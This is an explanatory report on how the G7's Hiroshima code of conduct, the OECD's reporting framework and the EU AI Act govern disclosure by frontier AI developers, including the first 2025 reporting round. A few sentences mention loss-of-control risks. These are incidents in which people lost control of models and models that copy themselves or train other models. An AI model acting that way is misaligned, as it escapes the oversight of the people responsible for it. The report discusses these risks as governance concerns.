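# How the G7 and the OECD Set Reporting Norms for Frontier AI, and How They Relate to EU Law

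## Who asks frontier developers to report, and what a report is

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, asked these companies to follow a voluntary code of conduct, the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports through the OECD, an organisation of 38 states, on how they apply the code. The European Union takes part in the work of both bodies. It also has a binding law, the AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer that sells in Europe may therefore publish a voluntary report on its safety practices and also have to describe them to a regulator that can fine it.

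### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The EU has participated fully since 1981, but it is not one of the seven and never holds the presidency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the group has no charter and no secretariat. The government holding the presidency sets the year's agenda, and ministers and envoys negotiate the texts before the leaders meet. Japan presided in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026; the United States follows in 2027. The G7 cannot pass laws, and its members do not always agree on a text. The summits of 2025 and 2026 both ended without a joint communiqué.

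The G7's priorities for AI have shifted with the host and over time. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group counted 24 AI commitments at the 2018 Charlevoix summit, 21 of which dealt with risks. The 2023 Hiroshima summit produced six commitments and the 2024 Apulia summit produced 25. At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" with 47 commitments, only eight of which recognised any risk by Kirton's count. Kirton also puts members' average compliance with their AI commitments at 92%. That figure is based on four assessed commitments, and it measures what governments did, so it does not show whether companies follow a code.

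The G7 has no staff to write a questionnaire and receive the answers. Under the Italian presidency, its members gave that job to the OECD and asked it to find ways of monitoring the code's voluntary adoption, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD was established by a 1960 treaty, and all seven G7 countries belong to it. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding but carry an expectation that governments will do their best to follow them. Much of the OECD's other work is collecting and comparing data. For example, its AI policy database covers almost 70 countries, by its own count.

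The OECD already had a text to build on. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI (inclusive growth; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; accountability) and five recommendations for national policy. The Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and much of the rest in May 2024, with generative AI in mind. The Council's additions include a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm.

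The principles most relevant to reporting are transparency and accountability. Under the transparency principle, developers and operators should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" about what their systems can and cannot do. Accountability includes keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions, and managing risk in every phase of a system's life. The later reporting framework supplies a form, a deadline and a named recipient, none of which are in the Principles.

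Fifteen founding members, including the EU, launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) as a separate initiative in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on responsible AI. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, partly to bring more developing countries into the debate, as Science|Business (2024) reported. It now has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*; Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and China is not a member. The abbreviation GPAI regularly causes confusion because European lawyers also use it for "general-purpose AI".

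### The European bodies

The European Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Office is not legally separate from the Commission. *Article 3*, the definitions page of the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission has enforcement powers that the G7 and the OECD lack. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists those that came into force in August 2026. The Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

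The AI Office works with two advisory bodies. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, coordinates the work of national authorities and advises on policy. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts on two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members advise on how to classify and test models and can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models.

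### Three names for the most capable models

The G7, the industry and the EU use different terms for roughly the same technology. The G7's term is "advanced AI system", which its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses for the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many purposes) and generative systems. The code sets no numerical threshold, so a company largely decides for itself whether the term applies.

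"Frontier model" began as a trade term and has no single definition. The AI Act does not define it, and Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that providers still partly decide what "frontier" means. California defined the term in a 2025 state law. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, a frontier model under that law is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computational operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The law also defines "large" frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

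The EU's category has the longest name, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the most machinery behind it. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. Systemic risk is large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that stems from the capabilities of the strongest models and can spread through everything that firms build on them. Under the rule in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category in either of two ways:

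- It has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations.
- The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the classification at the same time. The Commission says only a handful of companies currently make such models.

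Suppose that OpenAI trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Paris and San Francisco. This is thirty times the EU threshold, so the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and three times the Californian threshold, so it is a frontier model there. It is also an advanced AI system in the G7's sense, because it is one of the strongest generative models on the market. According to the OECD (2026), OpenAI was among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to complete a report under the new version of the framework. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU threshold but not the Californian one, and whether it was "advanced" in the G7's sense would be a matter of opinion.

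The European definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This gap matters for the most powerful models. The G7's Hiroshima code covers more here, since it is meant to apply from design onwards.

### Four kinds of report

People use the word "report" for documents with quite different readers and consequences.

The OECD collects **public reports on company practice**. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and renew them at least once a year. OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not check the substance of the answers, and a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD may remove a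 company from the list if its answers prove inaccurate or it acts inconsistently with them, but someone outside the OECD will usually have to discover the problem. Readers can compare the procedures that companies claim to have, but cannot learn from the reports whether employees follow them. Companies also have good reason to leave out trade secrets and the details of dangerous weaknesses.

A **confidential filing to a regulator** can contain those details. Developers can use the 2025 EU Code of Practice to show compliance with the AI Act. Those that sign it give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework, and a report on each model with systemic risk before its release. The AI Office can also ask for more information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's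 first requests for information*. A false answer is riskier in a confidential filing because the AI Office can demand further documents or test the model. However, the public sees at most a summary.

Even the regulator may miss some of the decisions behind a provider's safety work. Martino Lena argues that this work involves deciding what counts as "safe", which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. The objection is fair but somewhat overstated for companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice, because they must set out and justify the level of risk they accept, though they write the criteria themselves.

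**Documentation for customers** goes to firms that build a model into their own products. Signatories to the Code of Practice have 14 days to supply it after a request, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The standard form covers licences, technical specifications, approved uses, required software and hardware, training data and energy use. An engineer can use it to work out whether a model suits a task and how to connect it. The form has no heading for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it is a poor guide to whether the developer is careful. EU law requires this documentation and enforces the duty with the same fines as for the filings, and a dissatisfied customer can also take its business elsewhere. A ministry that buys a finished product is one step further down the supply chain and depends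 largely on what its supplier passes on.

An **incident report** is the only one of these documents that starts from something that went wrong. That makes it valuable evidence about whether the safeguards in the other documents worked, though it comes after the harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss may fall outside this definition. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have deadlines for telling the regulator, as short as two days where critical infrastructure is affected. The G7 also asks companies to share information on incidents, but sets no penalty for failing to do so.

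### How a voluntary norm becomes binding

A voluntary norm is a rule that an organisation can decline to follow without breaking the law, though it may damage its reputation or lose its place on a list. Binding law applies whether or not the organisation agrees, and an authority can enforce it. The G7 governments asked companies to follow the Hiroshima code while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Voluntary norms can become obligations in several ways.

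Legislators can put the norm into a statute, as the definition of an AI system shows most clearly. The OECD defines it as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The AI Act uses nearly the same sentence but moves the OECD's remark about varying autonomy and adaptiveness into the definition itself. The OECD says that the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition in laws or guidance. A statute can also point to outside norms without copying them. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's frontier definitions to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". These standards don't change Californian law automatically, because the legislature still has to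 act on the recommendation.

Industry standards work more indirectly. Under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither such a standard nor an approved code of practice has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The standard is voluntary, but not following it means more work and less certainty. If a standard included questions from the OECD's framework, providers would have some of the same incentive to answer them.

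Buyers could also make reporting a condition of purchase. A city that wants a chatbot could require in its tender that the supplier have a current OECD report. A supplier could still choose not to report, but it would lose the contract. For the winning supplier, a false statement could become a breach of contract. Governments already set a similar condition for one another. A country must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, which are otherwise optional, before it can join the Global Partnership on AI.

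Purchasing matters because the public sector in Europe buys and uses AI as well as making and enforcing the rules for it, through the EU institutions and national authorities. The AI Act's definitions of a provider and of a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, expressly include public authorities. Public bodies can report as well. RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and CEA, a French state research organisation, appear on the OECD's list of pledges from May 2026. Public buyers don't have the same information as regulators, because confidentiality rules cover what a developer files with the AI Office. A public hospital choosing a model therefore has to work mainly from published reports and whatever its supplier will tell it.

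## The Hiroshima code of 2023 and the countries behind it

The G7 leaders began the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that they described generative AI as "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors" and wrote that they needed to take stock of it immediately. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, states that the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, for discussions by the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance, copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as topics, but did not mention a code of conduct.

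The ministers announced the plan for a code on 7 September. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, they planned to include safety measures, a search for vulnerabilities, reports on the characteristics of AI systems, and risk management plans. All four are in the final text.

On 30 October, just over five months after the summit, the G7 leaders welcomed two finished documents. The International Guiding Principles for developers of advanced AI have eleven points. The Hiroshima code builds on them with more detailed guidance under eleven actions. The leaders also asked their ministers for a work plan by the end of the year.

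The digital ministers agreed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders issued a further statement on 6 December, according to the list of documents in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the framework's main parts as the code and another set of guiding principles, this time for "all AI actors". In September the ministers had planned guidance for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, but the titles of the October documents mentioned only developers. The December principles also covered those who deploy or use AI.

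### The eleven actions

The G7 calls on organisations to take these actions in proportion to the risks:

1. Find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with tests by the company's own staff and by independent outsiders.
2. After release, watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and deal with them.
3. Publish what each system can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share safety information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
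5. Write, follow and publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks, including privacy policies.
6. Protect models, data and servers against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff.
7. Where technically feasible, mark AI-generated content so that users can recognise it, for example with watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on social, safety and security risks, and invest in ways to reduce them.
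9. Give priority to systems that help with problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code's most specific passage lists risks that developers should consider in their tests. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. A reader can compare a company's published report with this list to see which risks the company left out.

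The code's wording varies in strength. Developers "commit" to devote attention to the listed risks and to invest in safety research, although the code contains no procedure for signing up to it. On training data and copyright, the G7 only encourages them to take appropriate measures. The G7 also describes some conduct as "not acceptable", such as developing or deploying systems in ways that undermine democratic values or facilitate terrorism, but nobody has the job of deciding when a company has done so.

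### What developers should disclose

The action on public reporting is the most developed of those that involve telling outsiders something. For every significant new release, a developer should publish a transparency report that covers:

- its evaluations of the risks to safety, security, society and human rights
- the system's capabilities, and any limits on performance that affect what it is suitable for
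- the system's effects on safety and society, such as discrimination or threats to privacy
- the results of red-teaming (tests in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) on whether it was fit to leave the development stage

The report should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output. The G7 set no minimum level of detail, so one company can publish forty pages on its failed tests while another publishes two pages of general assurances. Reports are also tied to releases, so this action does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even though the code as a whole applies from the design stage onwards.

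The wording on incidents is looser. Developers should "work towards" responsible sharing and reporting. The G7 wants them to share sensitive information: evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities (including unintended ones) and attempts to get around safeguards. They should give it to public authorities "as appropriate" while protecting intellectual property, which gives a reluctant company a reason to withhold some of it.

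A developer might learn, a week after a release, that someone has used its model to break into a hospital's network. It could call the national cybersecurity agency that afternoon, mention the case in a blog post a year later, or decide that a single break-in does not count as an incident. It would be hard to show that any of these choices breached the code.

The action on governance policies covers who assesses risks, who is accountable, how staff learn their duties, and what happens to personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs. The company should disclose these policies and the organisational arrangements for carrying them out, but it doesn't have to state how much risk it accepts.

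| | Public reports on systems | Information sharing and incidents | Governance policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | "New significant releases", with no definition of "significant" | No definition of an incident and no level of severity | A "risk-based approach", with no acceptable level of risk |
| **Deadline** | None; reports should stay up to date | None | None; regular updates |
| **Recipient** | The public, including deployers and users | Other developers, governments, civil society, academia and the public; no named authority | Not specified |
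| **Sanction** | None | None | None |

Some of this vagueness was hard to avoid. A deadline for incident reports is of little use unless somebody receives them, and the G7 would have had to choose an authority in one of its countries or create a new one. The G7 also invited universities, civil society groups and public bodies to endorse the code, and rules written for Google would not suit a university laboratory. But the G7 could have defined an incident without creating a new institution, and this would have made the reporting action much more useful. The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to work with the OECD and others on proposals for monitoring tools, which led to the reporting framework.

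### What governments wanted in 2023

The code came out on the same day as President Biden's executive order on AI, while the EU was finalising the AI Act, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported. The main participants were therefore at different stages of making their own AI rules, and wanted different things from the code.

The code offered the United States a way to spread abroad the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House in July. The American developer Inflection AI supported the code for this reason, writing in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that it built on the White House commitments and ensured that they would operate "not just in the US but globally". A company that has to make promises anyway gains from making the same ones everywhere, but the statement is still good evidence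 of how American industry understood the code at the time.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed the G7 leaders' statement. The code was meant to complement the EU's AI Act, according to Alzheimer Europe's *G7 Leaders’ Statement welcomes outcome of Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), a news item from a patients' organisation that follows EU policy. The G7 intended the voluntary code to precede more lasting rules. Because the Act was not yet law, the code was the quickest way for the EU to ask something of developers in the meantime.

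Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and needed a text that all the other members could accept. Inflection credited Japan with starting a wide-ranging review of the commitments that companies should make. In May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida pledged to lead work on global rules for generative AI together with like-minded countries, according to the Japanese news platform Nordot (2024). The United States and the EU were so far apart that a single global law was hardly possible, and the most Japan could realistically get was common ground between different legal systems.

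A sentence near the start of the code made these aims compatible by letting jurisdictions "take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". The EU could turn the actions into legal duties backed by fines, the United States could rely on companies' promises, Japan could issue guidance, and all three would still be applying the same code.

Agreement probably depended on this clause. Without it, the EU might have seemed to concede, in the middle of its own negotiations, that voluntary promises were enough, or the United States might have seemed to accept European-style regulation. This is an inference from the timing and the text, but it is hard to see what other wording both could have signed in October 2023.

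Because of the clause, the code cannot settle a dispute between regulators. If the EU ordered a developer to hand over a safety evaluation that American law allowed it to keep private, the EU and the United States could each say they were applying the code in their own way.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the December framework the first policy package of its kind from the G7's democratic leaders and a promising sign of international alignment. CAIDP also supports the process, but in June 2025 it told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law, which the clause allows but does not require.

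### The Friends Group, its partners and their plan

Japan then took the code to countries that had not helped write it. The Friends Group started in May 2024, on the day Kishida spoke at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. It began with 49 members, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa's count. A government that joins declares its support for the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process but takes on no duty to pass laws or make its companies report.

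Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later in 2024, according to the Japanese communications ministry's *News & Updates*. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025, bringing the group to 57 countries and one region, the EU. The total was the same in January 2026, when *The HAIP Reporting Framework* reviewed the process for two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). By March 2026 the group had 66 members.

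The group is closer to the G7 than it looks from these numbers. The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) lists all 27 EU member states and the four G7 countries outside the EU, which together made up 31 of the 57 countries. The three African members were Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria.

Attendance is another reason not to read too much into the total. The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. According to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), 34 of the 66 members attended, nine of them at ministerial level, and Brazil came as an observer. Peru and Switzerland, which were not on the October 2025 list, sent ministerial-level representatives.

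Companies and international organisations can join the Partners' Community, which Japan launched in February 2025 with 16 members. By March 2026 it had 38, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme. Members help governments to understand and apply the code. According to the ministry's *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, they are also supposed to encourage AI developers "in each country" to take part in the reporting framework.

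At the end of the Tokyo meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced its *Action Plan 2026*, a list of voluntary projects on governing AI and on putting it to use. Several of them bear on reporting:

- The OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry lead workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the reporting framework.
- Singapore and Japan are extending a comparison of the code with the AI governance guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.
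- SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on how to model large-scale risks from frontier AI.
- Fayston Preparatory School, a South Korean school, is comparing the reporting framework with the governance and accreditation systems of educational institutions.

Much of the rest is training, such as the AI courses that the World Bank and the Japanese ministry run in Japan for Friends Group members. The frontier developers are listed as supporting seminars and information sharing, but their individual entries contain little that is new. Anthropic's entry describes safety documents it already publishes, and Google's mentions its support for model cards, which are short structured descriptions of a model. The plan sets no target for the number of company reports and adds nothing to what companies should disclose. The G7 digital ministers welcomed it in one sentence of their May 2026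 declaration.

Japan has commercial as well as diplomatic reasons for this work. Its foreign ministry lists both managing AI's risks and expanding Japan's AI business globally among the aims of its work with other countries. The ministry also brought AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan in the week of the Tokyo meeting.

### Friends Group members whose companies could not report

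The OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in a jurisdiction that is an OECD member, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. Friends Group membership alone does not qualify a jurisdiction. Bogen and colleagues found in January 2026 that these rules excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

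As a result, Thai companies cannot use the reporting framework, even though Thailand's foreign ministry helps lead workshops that cover it. A Brazilian company can file a report because Brazil belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, although Brazil was only an observer in Tokyo.

The three EU countries, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, are a harder case. They were not among the 42 countries that signed the Recommendation in 2019, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. However, the EU itself has since adhered to it, and the OECD (2024) counted it among 47 adherents in May 2024. Bogen and colleagues leave open whether the EU's adherence is enough for companies in these three countries.

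The wording seems to favour the companies. The rule refers to a "jurisdiction", which the EU is, and the EU also takes part in the Global Partnership on AI. Still, a firm in Sofia would do well to ask the OECD before spending weeks on a report. If the narrower reading is correct, a Bulgarian provider of a general-purpose AI model must by law answer to the AI Office but cannot publish a voluntary report alongside its competitors in Paris.

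Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to every Friends Group member, and pointed to significant AI development in Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Nigeria. The OECD does not appear to have done this in version 2.0. It kept the eligible jurisdiction requirement in the pilot, and the changes it announced at the launch in May 2026 do not include a longer list of countries. Those changes concern a simpler form, separate questions for developers and deployers, links to a catalogue of tools, and newer technology such as AI agents.

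A country can still become eligible by meeting one of the conditions. Indonesia and Thailand have applied to join the OECD, and membership would make their companies eligible. Joining the Global Partnership on AI would do the same, but neither of the countries that joined in February 2026 was among the 13.

The gap has little effect on what the public learns about the most dangerous models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States. It does more to weaken the process's claim to be open to developing countries. Leaving aside the three EU members, seven of the ten excluded countries are in Southeast Asia, where Japan has worked hard to win support.

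### China's position

China is not in the Friends Group. Ten days before the G7 published the code, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out a different approach in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI development. It wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The ministry did not mention the G7, and its complaints about technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" were probably aimed more at American restrictions on chip exports than at a code of conduct.

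The G7 and China agree more on what the rules should say than on who should set them. China also called for testing and assessment based on risk, for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for human control at all times. In March 2024 it co-sponsored a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with the G7 countries. But in its initiative, China does not ask developers to publish anything comparable to the G7's transparency reports.

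China has since set up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The new body is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. That is hard to reconcile with what China said it wanted in 2023, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported.

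Some governments take part in both. Brazil, the observer in Tokyo, is one of the founders. Indonesia is another, and it had joined the Friends Group the year before and has also applied to join the OECD.

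## The first reporting round, 2025

When the G7 leaders published the Hiroshima code in October 2023, companies that followed it had no standard way to show that they did. The G7 and the OECD took a little over fifteen months to produce a questionnaire for this purpose.

### From the Trento declaration to the launch

During Italy's 2024 presidency, the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), better known as the Trento declaration, they committed to putting the code into practice, while accepting that policies would differ between members. Bogen and colleagues trace the reporting framework to this declaration because the ministers also promised to develop, with the OECD's support, ways of monitoring companies' voluntary use of the code.

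A G7 working group then asked the OECD to design the monitoring, and the leaders backed the idea at their Apulia summit, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from outside experts and tested it between July and 6 September 2024 on 20 organisations from 10 countries. The organisations included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms. Every G7 country except France and Italy was represented.

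The participants liked the code but were less happy with the questionnaire, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. They found questions repetitive, instructions unclear and key terms unexplained, and they worried about what would happen to sensitive information. The G7 planned to shorten the text, build an online form and create a brand for organisations that took part. It also planned to compare the questionnaire with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to do the same work twice.

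Much of the outside advice came from organisations that would later file reports. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape the framework for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Fourteen were companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. The other three were a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and the non-profit SaferAI. Because most of these organisations were companies, the questions were likely to be ones that companies could answer without embarrassment.

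OECD (2025) announced the launch on 7 February 2025, to coincide with the AI Action Summit in Paris. It said companies would provide "comparable information" on how they manage risk, and set 15 April as the deadline for the first reports. Thirteen companies, seven Japanese and six American, had already pledged to file. Twelve had reports online by 23 April, and Amazon, the last of the thirteen, followed on 31 October.

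### Seven sections and 39 questions

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* was a long form made up mostly of blank text boxes. Its sections follow the code's eleven actions fairly closely.

| Section | Questions | One of the things the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development |
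| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Which kinds of test results it publishes |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it tells others about incidents and misuse |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What it is doing to limit social and environmental risks |
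| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports education about AI |

Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, came with a yes-or-no box. The rest had open text fields with no minimum or maximum length. Even so, 18 of the 39 questions were phrased as yes-or-no questions ("Does your organization...", "Are relevant staff trained..."), and in several cases the OECD didn't ask how. For example, a company could truthfully give a one-word answer when asked whether it discloses privacy policies.

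Other questions covered too much at once. The one on information security had five parts, from protecting trade secrets to detecting disloyal employees. Incidents came up in at least three sections, and two neighbouring questions in the governance section asked how the organisation shares information about them. Pilot participants had complained about repetition, but this had evidently not led to a thorough edit.

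The OECD left out some obvious questions. It asked whether a company publishes the results of its safety tests, but did not ask for the results. It did not ask which models the answers covered, or when a practice began. It asked companies to describe their incident procedures, but not to state how many incidents they had recorded in the past year.

The form was open to almost anyone who worked with AI. Bogen and colleagues report that the OECD applied its ordinary definition of an AI system to "advanced" systems too, so companies with simple chatbots qualified alongside those with frontier models.

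The OECD told filers to allow about three to four hours, depending on how much information they had ready and how much internal coordination they needed. That seems optimistic for most large companies. Some people interviewed by Ema and colleagues said they mainly rearranged material their company had already published. Others had to collect new data and write new documents, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed.

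### The filing rules and their enforcement

Under the filing rules, each organisation vouches for its own answers and updates them every year. The OECD checks each report for completeness but not accuracy, then publishes it in full. It tells companies to leave out confidential data, which resolves the concern raised in the pilot but also removes the material outside experts would most like to see.

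In return, the organisation appears on a page that displays the HAIP Brand. According to the OECD's *HAIP Brand*, the logo combines a cherry blossom for Japan's presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots shaped like a neural network.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the page if:

- it turns out not to come from an eligible jurisdiction
- it has not filed for more than a year
- it misses the deadline for an extra submission that the OECD has requested
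- it acted out of line with its own report, or gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge.

There is no sign that the OECD has ever done this. On 30 November 2026, its public list still contained all 25 reports from the first round. Nine came from organisations whose year had run out without a newer report: Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, AI21, Milestone, ABEJA, KYP.ai, TELUS Digital and West Lake. The list is not conclusive, because the OECD could remove a name from the brand page and keep the old report in its archive. A newer report from TELUS, the parent company of TELUS Digital, might also cover its subsidiary.

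Some companies renewed their reports late. OpenAI and Microsoft published their first reports on 15 April 2025, and the OECD dates their next ones to the third quarter of 2026, at least fourteen months later instead of the required 12. The change to version 2.0 in May 2026 probably accounts for some of the delay. Neither company seems to have faced consequences.

Only one of the four rules, the one about acting against one's own report, concerns what a company does with its AI. To apply it, the OECD would have to compare a company's conduct with its answers, but it has said that it will not assess the substance of those answers. It can ask for supporting information that it does not publish, but the rules do not specify how it would use that information. The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a developer has contradicted a report of "rigorous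 testing" than a report that it tests every model for three months before release.

### The 24 reports of 2025

The first report came from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, on 15 February 2025. The OECD had published 19 reports by the beginning of May, and the total reached 24 in late November. The 25th, from the Indian IT company Infosys, followed on 29 December, too late to be included in the outside studies. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 earlier reports and list their lengths in an appendix.

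| Country | Reports | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 10 to 18 |
| United States | 7 | 10 to 60 |
| Canada | 2 | 23 and 43 |
| Germany | 2 | 9 and 27 |
| Denmark, Israel, Romania, South Korea | 1 each | 12 to 22 |

A report's length is a poor guide to how much the company has at stake. Microsoft's was the longest, at 60 pages. TELUS Digital's was second, at 43 pages, even though the company marked several sections as not applicable, saying it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic's was 10 pages, less than half the length of MGOIT's.

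The organisations also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with documentation of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two roles or took another approach. A bank comparing two suppliers could easily end up with one report on how a company builds AI and another on how a company uses it.

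Japan filed the most reports because its government started the Hiroshima process and has promoted it ever since. Seven of the country's nine filers had pledged before the launch. A laboratory at the University of Tokyo has also written a handbook for organisations that want to file. The University of Tokyo (2026) presented it at an event on how to prepare a report, and described Japan as leading international disclosure on AI governance. That is true by number of reports, but the American reports were longer, with a median of 28 pages against 15 for the Japanese ones, and most of the frontier developers in the round were American.

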